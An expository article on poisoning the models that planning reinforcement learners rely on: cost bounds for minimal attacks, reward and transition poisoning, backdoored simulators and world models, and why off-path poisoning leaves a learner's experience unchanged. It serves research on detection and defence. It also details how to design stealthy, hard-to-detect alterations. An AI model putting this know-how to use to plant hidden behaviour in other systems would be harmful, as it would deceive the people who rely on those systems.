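# Can a planning learner detect that its model has been poisoned? Detection, defences and their costs

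## Planning with a supplied model, and how the model can be poisoned

A planning learner is a program that works out how to behave from a model of its environment, which describes what is likely to follow each action in a given situation. Usually someone else supplies the model. It may be a table of probabilities that an engineer compiled, a physics simulator that a company released, or a neural network that a laboratory trained on recorded robot movements. Model poisoning means deliberately altering the model, or the data or software behind it, to change what the learner does. The learner still calculates correctly, but it finds the best plan for the altered model rather than for its real environment.

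The problem belongs to the security of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to choose actions that bring reward. Around 2020, researchers studied it mostly in tasks small enough to write out as a table. By 2026, they were attacking robot simulators and large learned models.

### Markov decision processes and value iteration

Most of this work describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice from 1950s operations research. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. The transition probability P(s'|s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s' after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the average reward for that step. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by g^t, where the discount factor g is a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state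 and action.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a policy in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards for a learner that starts there and follows the policy. Since 1 + g + g² + … adds up to 1/(1 − g), no value can exceed Rmax/(1 − g), where Rmax is the largest possible reward. With g = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, this bound is 100.

Take a learner that delivers parcels. At the start of each round it stands at a depot and picks route A or route B. A completed delivery pays 1, a failed one pays nothing, and either way the learner returns to the depot for the next round. The true model is the MDP that governs the real environment; the supplied model is the MDP the learner plans with. Here the two match on route A and differ on route B. (The values count each round as one step of discounting, with g = 0.99.)

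| Route | Chance of delivery, true model | Chance of delivery, supplied model | Value of always taking it, true model | Value of always taking it, supplied model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 | 60 |

A common way to compute the plan is value iteration, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, use as a building block of their own algorithm. It takes a few steps:

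1. Set the estimated value of every state to zero.
2. For each state and action, add the expected immediate reward to g times the average estimated value of the states that may follow, using the transition probabilities as weights.
3. Replace each state's estimate with the highest of its sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, then choose in each state the action with the highest sum.

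At the depot, the first pass gives 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, so the depot's estimated value becomes 0.7. The second pass gives 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.7 = 1.393 for A and 1.293 for B. The estimate climbs towards 70, but A stays 0.1 ahead on every pass, so the planner picks A. B would actually have earned 0.9 a round, so the learner loses 0.2 a round, or 20 of a possible 90 in total discounted reward.

When the estimates have settled they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write in this form:

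Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + g · Σ P(s'|s, a) · max Q\*(s', a')

The sum is over the possible next states s', and the maximum is over the next actions a'. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. R and P both come from the supplied model. The equation uses no observations from the real depot, so more computation on the same model will never reveal the altered number.

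### Planning learners and online learners

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish two kinds of victim. An offline planning agent receives an MDP and computes an optimal policy from it. An online learning agent doesn't know the rewards and transitions at first, so it acts, observes the reward and the next state, and adjusts. An online learner at the depot would occasionally try route B and find that about nine runs in ten succeed.

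An attacker can mislead a planner by altering the model once, before planning starts. To mislead an online learner, the attacker has to falsify rewards or next states while the learner acts, possibly for as long as it goes on learning, so Rakhsha and colleagues measure the cost of that attack as an average over time. In both settings the attacker has a target policy, the behaviour it wants the learner to adopt. For a planner, Rakhsha and colleagues also require the target policy to beat every other policy in the poisoned model by a set margin. At the depot the target policy is "always take A" and the margin is 0.1 a round.

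In practice, the line between planning and learning is less clear. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, which McGill University (2026) follows in its lecture slides, defines planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. This includes a program that learns by trial and error inside a simulator, because the simulator is its model. Even after millions of simulated deliveries, such a program is still a planning learner with respect to the real depot, and it has never driven the real route B.

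### Three ways to supply a model, and where an attacker can reach each

The simplest model is a table that lists the probabilities of what follows each action in each state. An attacker with write access can edit this table directly. Rakhsha and colleagues analyse this case, with an attacker who knows the true MDP and replaces it with a poisoned one before the learner plans. They show that, under mild conditions, the attacker can make the learner adopt any target policy.

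An attacker who cannot change the table directly may still be able to change the records used to estimate it. The learner that Ma and colleagues study estimates the table from a batch of records, then plans on the estimates. It takes each transition probability to be the share of times that outcome followed that action in that state, and each reward to be the average of the recorded rewards. If 90 of 100 logged runs on route B succeeded, an attacker who relabels 30 of them as failures produces the 0.6 in the example. Ma and colleagues allow their attacker to change only the recorded rewards. They prove that this is enough to make the learner adopt any target policy, provided the records contain every state-action pair at least once.

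A transition table built from falsified records is still well formed. Jamieson points out in lecture slides on the "estimate P, then plan" method that empirical frequencies always form valid transition probabilities, and this also holds for falsified counts. Checking that each row adds up to 1 will therefore find only clumsy edits to the table.

A simulator is a program that takes an action and returns a next state. Developers train robots in simulators because real hardware is slow, expensive and breakable, and they often download the simulator or rent computing time from a provider that runs it for them. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider what a malicious simulator developer or cloud provider could do. Unlike in the table case, this attacker may be unable to change the rewards or even see them, because common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo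 and PyBullet return only states, and the user's own code works out the reward. The attacker also may not know what task the victim will train on. Rathbun and colleagues still planted a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen signal appears, by changing which states follow the learner's actions.

The newest kind of supplied model is the world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action, usually a neural network. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes how developers train one and how an agent plans with it. Developers train the network on records of a state, an action and the state that came next, adjusting it to reduce the squared distance between its prediction and the recorded next state. Many agents then plan by model predictive control. At each step, the planner runs candidate sequences of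 actions through the network, adds up the predicted rewards and executes only the first action of the best sequence. It then plans again from the state it has actually reached. Such an agent receives real observations at every step, which the planner at the depot might not, but standard planning uses them as starting points for the next prediction and does not check the last prediction against them.

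According to Hu and colleagues, an attacker can poison a world model through fine-tuning. A developer pretrains the model on a large general data set, then periodically adapts it with local recordings from a deployed robot, an edge device or a simulation client. Tampering with these recordings is easier than corrupting the pretraining data or overwriting the finished network. It could be done through a compromised logging path or data-aggregation service, or by an insider with write access. Their attacker replaces the recorded next state in a limited share of the records and leaves the current state, action and reward unchanged.

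Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, survey the other ways poison can enter a model, including web-scale training data, malicious adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and software updates. They also describe how a compromised world model that generates synthetic training examples can corrupt the systems trained on them, even if those systems never used the altered data. Tracing the origin of a planning learner's model may therefore take several steps.

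### How much a small error can cost

Every learned model is somewhat wrong, so an error is a concern only if it can do enough harm, and judging that requires a measure of its size. One such measure is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It is also the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. On route B, a delivery has probability 0.9 under the true model and 0.6 under the supplied model, so the distance is 0.3. On route A, the two models agree, so the distance is zero.

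Kearns and Singh proved the basic result, the simulation lemma, because they needed to know how accurately a learner must estimate an environment before it can trust a plan. If all rewards and transition probabilities in one MDP are close enough to those in another, any given policy earns nearly the same in both. Their own version compares the probabilities one by one. Later authors restated it in a handier form. Let rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, let the two models differ by at most e in any reward, and let their transition distributions differ by at most d in total variation for any state and action. Then the values of any policy in the two models differ by at most

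e/(1 − g) + g · d · Rmax/(1 − g)²

In a single step, the models can differ by up to e in reward. They can also send a share d of the probability to different states. Since values range between 0 and Rmax/(1 − g), this misplaced share can change the value by at most g · d · Rmax/(1 − g). Any difference in value at the next state carries over, multiplied by g. Adding up these contributions over all future steps means dividing by 1 − g again, which gives the formula.

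The square in the second term makes small errors dangerous. If g = 0.99, d = 0.01, Rmax = 1 and e = 0, the rewards are exactly right and the transition probabilities are off by one percentage point. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, and the largest possible value is 100, so the lemma alone guarantees almost nothing about the value of a policy even when the model is 99% right at every step.

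That figure is a loose upper bound. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the standard proof adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 1. They instead track how much the two predicted distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − d)^t after t steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives an exact worst case of 1/(1 − g) − (1 − e)/(1 − g(1 − d)), or about 49.7 with the numbers above.

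They also construct a case that attains the bound. In one model, the learner stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at each step, and the state's value is 100. In the other, the learner has a 0.01 probability at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit, which lowers the value to about 50.3. An error of one percentage point can therefore shift the value by about half, although it cannot shift it by 99.

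The lemma compares one policy in two models, whereas a planner uses the model to choose among policies. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the value error, because in the worst case the supplied model overrates the chosen policy by the full error and underrates the best one by the same amount. In the depot, only the underrating occurs. The supplied model values "always A" correctly but undervalues "always B" by 30, so the learner chooses "always A" and loses 20.

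The location of a model error matters as much as its size. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the lemma, with a looser constant, that averages the transition error over the state-action pairs the policy visits. For "always A" this average is zero however badly the table misstates route B, so a learner on route A earns exactly what the supplied model predicts. Ordinary modelling errors aren't placed deliberately and will seldom add up to anything like the worst case, but an attacker can choose where to put them.

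### What counts as detection

A learner detects poisoning when it decides from its observations that the supplied model is false and can state how often such decisions are wrong. A vague sense that deliveries are going badly does not count, nor does an anomaly score without an error rate. The learner can err by rejecting a true model (a false alarm) or accepting a false one (a miss).

Suppose the learner drives route B ten times and rejects the supplied model if eight or more runs succeed. If the true chance of success is 0.6, as in the supplied model, the learner raises a false alarm about 17% of the time. If the true chance is 0.9, it misses the poisoning about 7% of the time. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses, and more runs can reduce both.

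Duan, Savas and colleagues (2021) state the problem in general form in *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes*. Several candidate MDPs share the same states and actions but have different transition probabilities. One candidate is correct, and the observer sees a single history of states and actions. With two candidates, the observer compares the probability of the history under each and chooses one. Detection is "asymptotically perfect" if the probability of error goes to zero as the history grows, whatever the prior odds. Duan and colleagues stress that this depends on the policy as well as the candidates, because the policy determines which transitions the observer sees.

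Unlike an observer, the victim of poisoning has only one of the candidate models, the false one. It can calculate the 17% in advance from the supplied model, but the 7% depends on the true success rate, which it doesn't know. Any stated miss rate therefore depends on an assumed size of alteration.

A learned world model is never exactly right, so the learner has to test whether the model's error is larger than ordinary training error would explain. Even the false-alarm rate of that test depends on an assumption about how large ordinary training error is. Hu and colleagues designed their attack to keep the model's error within that ordinary range. Detection also does not establish intent, because an outdated table and a sabotaged one can fail the same test by the same amount.

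Researchers take four views of what a planning learner can do about a poisoned model. The most pessimistic is that the learner cannot detect the poisoning while it follows its plan, because the plan can keep it away from the actions whose outcomes would reveal the change. A second view is that testing the model against the world exposes the poisoning, provided the learner deliberately tries actions for which the poisoned and original models predict different results. A third is that the learner should not try to decide whether its model is poisoned, and should instead plan for the worst model it considers possible or use learning methods that tolerate some corrupted experience. The fourth is that the main defence must come from whoever can secure the source of the table, simulator or training data, and repair the learner's policy if that fails.

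## How little an attacker has to change

All four views depend on the size of the alteration. At the depot, one false number was enough to change the plan. If an attacker had to rewrite half a transition table, a crude comparison with an older copy would expose the change. Rakhsha and colleagues studied how far the depot result generalises by looking for the smallest alteration that makes a planner adopt a given target policy.

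In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) let the attacker alter either the rewards or the transition probabilities, and assumed a learner that maximises its average reward per step. In an extended version later that year, Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker alter both at once and added learners that discount future rewards.

### The attacker's problem

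The attacker starts with the true MDP, a target policy and a margin m. It looks for the cheapest altered MDP in which

score(target policy) ≥ score(π) + m, for every other policy π.

The score is the discounted sum of rewards multiplied by 1 − g, which makes it a weighted average reward per step. At the depot, "always A" scores 0.7 and "always B" scores 0.9 in the true model. The margin rules out ties, which a planner could break either way, and allows for some error in the planner's calculations.

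For each state and action, the cost of the alteration is

C_r · |change in reward| + C_p · Σ |change in transition probability|,

where the sum runs over the possible next states. It equals twice the total variation distance, because any probability taken from one next state has to go to another. The weights C_r and C_p set the relative price of changing rewards and transitions. Rakhsha and colleagues combine the costs of all state-action pairs with a p-norm: they raise each cost to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the plain total. As p goes to infinity it becomes the largest single cost, which is the usual measure for attacks on planners.

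Small attacks are not always hard to detect, although these papers treat them as if they were. When an attack is measured by its largest change to any entry, changing every entry by 0.1 counts the same as changing only one by 0.1. This measure also doesn't account for whether the learner will ever try the altered action, which strongly affects its chance of noticing the attack.

The altered MDP must also keep at least a fraction δ of every original transition probability, so the attacker can make an outcome very rare but not impossible. This keeps the MDP ergodic, which here means that every policy has some chance of visiting every state. The theory depends on that property, and tasks with a dead end, such as those where a robot can break beyond repair, don't have it.

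### Checking neighbours instead of every policy

In this form, the problem is too large to solve, because the target policy has to outperform every other policy and each comparison adds a constraint. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |A|^|S| policies, so 100 states and two actions give about 10^30 constraints.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker can ignore nearly all other policies and consider only the target policy's neighbours, which choose a different action in exactly one state. If the target policy beats each neighbour by at least m, it beats every other policy by at least m. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours and one constraint for each, so a problem with 100 states and two actions has 100 constraints.

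The proof uses a known identity, which expresses the difference in score between the target policy and any other policy as a sum over states. Each term multiplies the share of time the other policy spends in a state by the value lost by deviating from the target policy once in that state. A neighbour deviates in only one state, so its sum has a single term. If the target policy beats all its neighbours, then every single deviation loses value, no term in any other policy's sum is negative, and the target policy is the only optimum.

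That shows the target policy scores higher, but not yet that it does so by at least m. A policy might differ from the target policy in five states, for example. Because the target policy is better, switching back to the target action in at least one of those states does not lower the score. The same step can be repeated until only one difference is left. The resulting policy is a neighbour, so it trails the target policy by at least m. The score never fell along the way, so the original policy also trails by at least m.

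### What sets the price

How much an attacker has to change depends mainly on the advantage that the attack has to cancel. Let V(s) be the value, in the true model, of following the target policy from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a once and following the target policy afterwards. The gap at s and a is Q(s, a) − V(s), or zero if that is negative. Where the target action is already the best choice, the gap is zero and the attacker has to change at most enough to create the margin.

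The identity used in the neighbour proof also relates the gap to the harm. The target policy's loss per step, compared with the best policy, is a weighted average of such differences, so it cannot exceed the largest gap. To make the learner lose 0.2 a step, an attacker must close a gap of at least 0.2 somewhere. At the depot, that gap is exactly 0.2.

An attacker can close a gap by lowering the reward of the rival action or by making that action lead to worse states. The second method depends on the spread of state values, sp(V), which is the difference between the highest and lowest V(s). If all states are equally good, changing where an action leads has no effect.

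The prices then decide between the two methods. Lowering a reward by one unit lowers Q(s, a) by one unit and costs C_r. Moving a share t of probability from a good state to the worst one lowers Q(s, a) by g · t times the difference between their values, and costs 2 · C_p · t. Per unit of cost, moving probability is the better buy when

g · C_r · (value of the good state − value of the worst state) > 2 · C_p.

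In their simulations, Rakhsha and colleagues weight changes to rewards by C_r = 3 and changes to transition probabilities by C_p = 1, with a discount factor of g = 0.99. With those weights, redirecting probability from one state to another takes a smaller weighted change than altering the reward whenever the two states differ in value by more than about 0.67.

This comparison yields an explicit attack, and the cost of that attack is the upper bound in their Theorem 1. For each action the target policy doesn't take, the attacker ranks the possible next states by value. It moves probability from the best ones to the worst one, as far as δ permits and for as long as this is the better buy and doesn't overshoot the gap. It closes the rest of the gap by cutting the reward. In symbols,

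cost ≤ ‖ C_p · G + C_r · (gap_m − F) ‖_p.

G is the total change in transition probabilities for each state and action, F is the part of the gap that this change closes, and the double bars stand for the p-norm. gap_m is the gap plus an allowance for the margin. The allowance grows with the time the target policy needs to get from one state to another. This is because a deviation in a rarely visited state barely affects the score, so the attacker has to make that deviation correspondingly worse to create a margin of m.

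The lower bound holds for any successful attack, however clever:

cost ≥ (1 − g + g · δ · α) / (2/C_r + g · sp(V)/C_p) · (largest gap).

To make the target policy optimal, the attacker must shift some Q-values relative to others by at least the largest gap. The denominator measures how far a unit of the attack budget can shift Q-values directly, through rewards and through transitions. The numerator accounts for compounding, since changing one step also changes the value of every step leading up to it. α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. When α is large, different actions soon lead to the same states, so changes compound less.

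The lower bound gives the defender only a weak guarantee. Rakhsha and colleagues set δ = 0.0001 in the simulations, so the numerator is about 0.01 in any environment. The bound rules out attacks that change almost nothing, but still allows attacks that make very small changes.

For attacks on rewards alone, the conference paper gives a simpler pair of bounds. With the largest-cost measure and a reward price of 1, the cheapest attack costs between α/2 times the largest gap_m and the largest gap_m. The depot example shows where both bounds come from if we treat it as a single state in which the chance of delivery is the average reward. Both routes lead back to the depot, so α = 1, and gap_m for route B is 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.3. The bounds are therefore 0.15 and 0.3. An attacker who leaves route A alone has to lower B from 0.9 to 0.6, a change of 0.3. An attacker willing to falsify both routes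 can raise A to 0.85 and lower B to 0.75, a change of only 0.15 to each, but this puts a false number on the route the learner will actually drive.

### The simulations

Rakhsha and colleagues tried the attacks on two small environments. The first is a chain of four states with the actions "left" and "right". An action works as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the learner lands in a random state. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and the reward of the fourth varies between −5 and 5 across experiments. The target policy is to always go right. The second environment is a navigation task with nine states and two actions per state, in which three states give a reward of −2.5 and two give 1. In both environments, the reward depends only on the state. The researchers varied the margin from 0 to 1 and measured each attack by its largest single change.

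Attacks that could alter rewards succeeded at every margin in both environments, although larger margins required larger changes. Attacks on transitions alone failed on the chain once the margin exceeded 0.75. In the conference paper, where the learner maximises its undiscounted average reward, the limit on the same chain was 0.85. Joint attacks on rewards and transitions could require much smaller changes than attacks on either alone. They also required much smaller changes than joint attacks confined to actions that the target policy never takes, known as off-path poisoning, which keep the learner's actual route truthful.

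An attack on transitions alone can fail because it only redistributes the environment's existing rewards. If all rewards lie within m of one another, no policy can beat another by more than m, whatever the transitions. Rakhsha and colleagues give a condition that guarantees such an attack exists. For every rival action with a gap to close, the target action's lead in immediate reward plus its lead in future value over the worst state, less a small correction for δ, must be at least m · (1 + D). Here D is the longest average time the target policy needs to get from one state to another. If the condition holds, the attacker can send the rival actions to the worst state.

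The limits of 0.75 and 0.85 are tentative because Rakhsha and colleagues found them with a heuristic search. Finding the best attack on transitions is a non-convex problem, so a standard solver can get stuck on a solution that changes more than necessary. The problem is non-convex because altering transitions also alters how often each policy visits each state, which makes the constraints multiply one unknown by another. The heuristic generated a pool of altered transition tables that favour the target policy, solved an easier off-path problem from each, and kept the result that required the least change. A better search might find attacks at margins above these limits, as well as joint attacks that require less change than the reported ones.

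They also lengthened the chain and recorded how long each attack took to compute.

| Attack | 4 states | 30 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.06 s | 0.61 s |
| Rewards and transitions, off-path | 0.06 s | 0.34 s | 1.27 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 24.73 s | 126.97 s |
| Rewards and transitions, anywhere | 8.35 s | 64.98 s | 273.20 s |

The two fast attacks are convex problems, which standard software solves exactly. The off-path problem splits into a small problem for each state and rival action, because the attacker does not change the target policy's path and can compute that policy's values in advance. The joint attack is the slowest, but it still takes under five minutes at 100 states, so computing time is no obstacle for tables of this size. Rakhsha and colleagues left large and continuous environments to future work.

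### The same price in falsified records

The idea of changing an environment to change behaviour predates research on poisoning. In the late 2000s, researchers studied how an interested party could adjust rewards to teach an agent a desired policy. The same mathematics applies to attacks, and Ma and colleagues used it to attack a learner that estimates its model from a batch of records. Rakhsha and colleagues adapted their proof of the lower bound.

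In Ma and colleagues' version, the attacker changes individual recorded rewards. Let Δ be the largest amount by which any rival action beats the target action in the model estimated from clean data, plus the margin, which here applies to Q-values in each state and not to overall scores. If we measure an attack by its largest change to any single record, the smallest successful attack is between (1 − g)/2 · Δ and (1 + g)/2 · Δ. These bounds don't depend on the number of records, so a larger data set gives no protection by this measure. If we measure the total change instead, the upper bound grows in proportion to the number of records, and the lower bound grows with the number of records for the least-recorded state-action pair. A log that covers every state-action pair many times therefore forces the attacker to make a larger total change. The attacker can compute Δ from the clean records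 and know roughly how large the changes must be before designing the attack.

Ma and colleagues' smallest experiment has two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying pays 1, moving pays 0, and the data set has one record for each pair of state and action. With g = 0.9, staying is worth 10, and moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the learner to move every time, with a margin of 1, so Δ = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2. The smallest change that achieves this swaps the rewards, so that moving pays 1 and staying pays 0. Its size, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, is 2. Their theorem puts the size between 0.1 and 3.8, a wide range even for four records.

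The attacker has less choice in continuous control. Ma and colleagues also attacked a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic loss. This controller always sets its action as a linear function of the state, whatever the data, so the attacker can impose only linear policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss. The result that any target policy is attainable applies to the tabular case, where each state has its own entry for the attacker to adjust.

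### What the attacker has to know

Rakhsha and colleagues' strongest assumption is that the attacker knows the true MDP exactly, which they note was standard in the field. Their attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the planner uses, because any correct planner will find the same optimal policy when one policy beats all others.

An attacker who edits a finished table doesn't need to know the true MDP, although the framework assumes this knowledge. The planner's choice depends only on the table it receives, and anyone who can write to that table can usually read it too. The attacker can therefore run the whole optimisation on the clean table, and the target policy will beat the alternatives by the chosen margin in the poisoned table, even if the clean table was inaccurate. Ma and colleagues' attacker already works this way, using estimates from the clean records. However, an attacker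 who doesn't know the true model can't be sure how much reward the learner will actually lose by following the target policy, or which altered entries the learner's own observations would contradict.

The assumption matters more for simulators, where the attacker may be able to change a physical setting without knowing how it affects each transition. Xu (2022), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, gives gravity and friction as examples and argues that third parties can often access them. The experiments in this line of work altered terrain and wind.

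*Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) considers a less informed attacker, which may not know how the victim learns. The victim learns to cross a grid of cells with different elevations, and its chance of moving from one cell to the next depends on the difference in height. The attacker, also a reinforcement learner, knows how elevation affects movement. At intervals during the victim's training, it observes the victim's current policy and adjusts the elevations. It is penalised both for changing the terrain and for any remaining difference between the victim's behaviour and the target behaviour. The attacker trains on a stand-in learner with a known algorithm, then attacks the real victim.

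The victim took the attacker's chosen action in 95% of the targeted states. An existing attack that falsified rewards reached 40%, or 85% when it could also interfere with the victim's stored value estimates. Attacks practised on one of three learning algorithms exceeded 80% against victims using the others. Xu and colleagues argue that the attacks transfer because the environment determines the best policy, while the algorithm only affects how efficiently a learner finds it.

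A year later, *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) described an attacker with even less knowledge, which knows neither the victim's algorithm nor the environment's dynamics and sees only sequences of the victim's states and actions. A neural network compresses each sequence into a short list of numbers, and two other networks use the list to predict the victim's next action and the environment's next state. The attacker compares the victim's list with one computed from examples of the desired behaviour, and changes the environment to bring the two closer.

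On the grid, this attack did about as well as the version that knew the dynamics. Learning the strategy took 83,066 seconds, or about 23 hours, compared with 69,537 seconds for the better-informed attacker. Xu and colleagues then moved to LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with continuous states, where the attacker controls the wind during training. The attacker aimed to make the craft hover near one of the flags instead of landing. Two common deep-learning victims learned to do this within two or three rounds of interference, and continued when they returned to the natural environment. Success meant a similarity above 90% between the compressed lists, so it was measured using the attacker's own network, but plots of the trajectories also showed the craft hovering.

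These experiments show that an attacker can succeed without the true MDP, but the changes it makes are far from minimal. In one of the 2021 grid worlds, the attacker raised the probability that an action would leave the victim standing still by 0.793, compared with a shift of 0.3 at the depot. In the 2022 grid world, the terrain deviated from its natural state by 54% when the attacker ignored the size of its changes, and by 40% when it gave their size equal weight with success. The attack also took longer to learn as that weight increased, from under 300 episodes at a low weight to 800 at equal weight. Physical settings are also hard to target precisely. A stronger wind affects every action the craft takes, so the attacker can't limit the errors in the victim's model to actions the victim will avoid.

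Because the black-box attacker knows less, it needs examples of the desired behaviour in the natural environment. For LunarLander, Xu and colleagues produced these by training a separate agent with modified rewards. The attacker also has to watch a learner train and intervene repeatedly. A company that hosts a simulator could do that, but an attacker with one chance to alter a finished table could not. Xu and colleagues assume throughout that the victim doesn't notice its environment changing and trains as usual, and they leave defences to later work.

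## The view that a learner cannot see the poisoning while it follows its plan

A planning learner can check for an altered model in two ways. It can inspect the model before planning, and once it acts it can compare the model's predictions with what happens. On the most pessimistic view, an attacker can defeat both checks as long as the learner follows its plan exactly. To do so, the attacker has to supply a well-formed model and leave the target policy's own actions unaltered, which usually requires a larger alteration elsewhere.

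### Nothing in the model contradicts itself

A well-formed but false table is still a valid MDP. A planner can solve it as easily as a true one, so successful planning is no evidence that the model is right.

An attack that changes the rewards very little can still leave a pattern. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies attackers who make the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes, that lets the target policy win by a set margin. Such an attacker stops pushing a rival action down once it trails by exactly that margin. In a table with hundreds of states, dozens of alternatives that all trail by exactly 0.1 would be unlikely to arise by chance. However, the paper uses this pattern to work out what the true rewards might have been, and it assumes that the learner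 already knows it faces an attack of this kind. An attacker who expects the learner to check for the pattern could push each rival slightly further down by a different amount, with little additional change to the rewards.

*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) considers a victim that knows the attacker's whole strategy. This victim can undo any fixed change, such as always subtracting 0.3 from route B's chance of delivery, so the attacker picks the false model at random. Suppose route A succeeds 70% of the time and route B either 90% or 50%, with equal odds. The attacker tosses a coin to decide which of the two tables to supply, regardless of which is true. The table then carries no information about route B, and the victim has to guess. A wrong guess loses 0.2 a round in either case, or 20 in total discounted reward, so the expected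 loss is 10 whatever the victim does.

In general, Lu and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least ε · P_e, where ε is a lower limit on the loss from a wrong policy and P_e is the chance that the best possible guess about the true model is wrong. With N equally likely models and a table that gives no information about which one is true, P_e is 1 − 1/N. The proof requires a finite list of candidate models with known probabilities and a different best policy for each. It also covers only what the learner can infer from the poisoned model. A learner that later acts in the real environment gets new evidence, unless its plan keeps it away from the altered entries.

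### The planned route looks the same in both models

Rakhsha and colleagues formulate an attack that has this effect. Their off-path problem, which they label (P2), keeps the goal and margin of the general attack and adds two constraints for every state s:

R̂(s, π†(s)) = R(s, π†(s)) and P̂(s'|s, π†(s)) = P(s'|s, π†(s)) for every next state s'.

π† is the target policy, and the hats mark the poisoned model. The constraints keep the target policy's own actions truthful, as the original depot attack does by altering only route B.

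Now let the learner follow the target policy for n steps. The probability that it passes through a particular series of states is

Pr(s₀, …, sₙ) = d₀(s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, π†(s₀)) · … · P(sₙ|sₙ₋₁, π†(sₙ₋₁)),

where d₀(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀, which the attack doesn't change. Every other factor is a transition probability for an action that the target policy takes, and the constraints keep all of these at their true values. Every possible history is therefore exactly as probable under the poisoned model as under the true one. The same holds when the history includes rewards, provided the attacker also leaves their distribution along the path unchanged and not just their average.

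By Bayes' rule, the learner should multiply its prior odds of poisoning by the ratio of these two probabilities. That ratio is always 1, so a learner that starts with a 1% probability that its model is poisoned should still have a 1% probability after ten million steps. A fixed test does no better, because any rule for rejecting the model will reject a poisoned model exactly as often as an unpoisoned one. A test that catches 90% of poisoned models would also raise a false alarm on 90% of unpoisoned ones.

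At the depot, 10,000 rounds on route A produce about 7,000 deliveries, as both models predict. Route B would have produced about 9,000, but the record contains no evidence of this.

Randomness in the environment doesn't help the learner detect the poisoning. In Rakhsha and colleagues' chain of states, an action sometimes lands the learner in a random state, but the constraints apply in every state, so the model remains accurate wherever the learner ends up while it follows its plan. The result would fail if a faulty motor sometimes made the learner take a different action and the learner recorded the action it actually took, because it would then have data on an altered entry.

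The result also covers an attacker who edits a finished table without knowing the true model. If the attacker leaves the target policy's entries unchanged, the clean and poisoned tables will share any existing errors in those entries, and the learner's record will fit both tables equally well.

Small changes along the path weaken the result only gradually. If the two models differ by at most d in total variation for every action the learner takes, a test's detection rate after n steps can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. If an attacker overstates route A by 0.01, for example, the detection rate of a ten-round test exceeds its false-alarm rate by less than 10 percentage points.

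This precision is easiest to achieve in a table, where each action has its own entries. A neural network uses the same weights to predict the effects of many actions, so training it on false records for one action can also change its predictions for others. Hu and colleagues poison such networks, but they don't claim that the poisoned models are indistinguishable from clean ones, because the measured deviation varies between environments.

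### Underrated alternatives, overrated targets and the cost of hiding

An attacker can make the target policy look best by making the alternatives look worse or the target itself look better. Off-path poisoning uses only the first method, so the learner's returns still match the forecast.

The depot attack that changes both routes combines the two methods. Each route's chance of delivery again serves as its average reward, and both attacks create a margin of 0.1.

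| | Altered value for A (true: 0.7) | Altered value for B (true: 0.9) | Forecast for 100 rounds on A | Average result | Largest change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route B only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 70 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both routes | 0.85 | 0.75 | 85 | 70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

A learner that expects 85 deliveries and makes 70 has reason to doubt its model, because 70 is more than four standard deviations below the forecast if the 85% figure is true. But when the attacker changes only route B, the same 70 deliveries match the forecast.

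Changing only route B doubles the largest change but leaves the total the same, so whether a hidden attack has to be larger depends on how we measure its size. Rakhsha and colleagues measured the largest change in their simulations of planners, and by that measure off-path attacks had to be much larger than unrestricted joint ones.

An attacker who makes the smallest possible change may leave evidence along the learner's path. Staying hidden usually requires larger changes to the other actions. Comparing the table with an older copy could reveal these changes, which the learner would never discover from its own experience. The argument that the learner cannot detect the poisoning is therefore strongest when no such copy exists.

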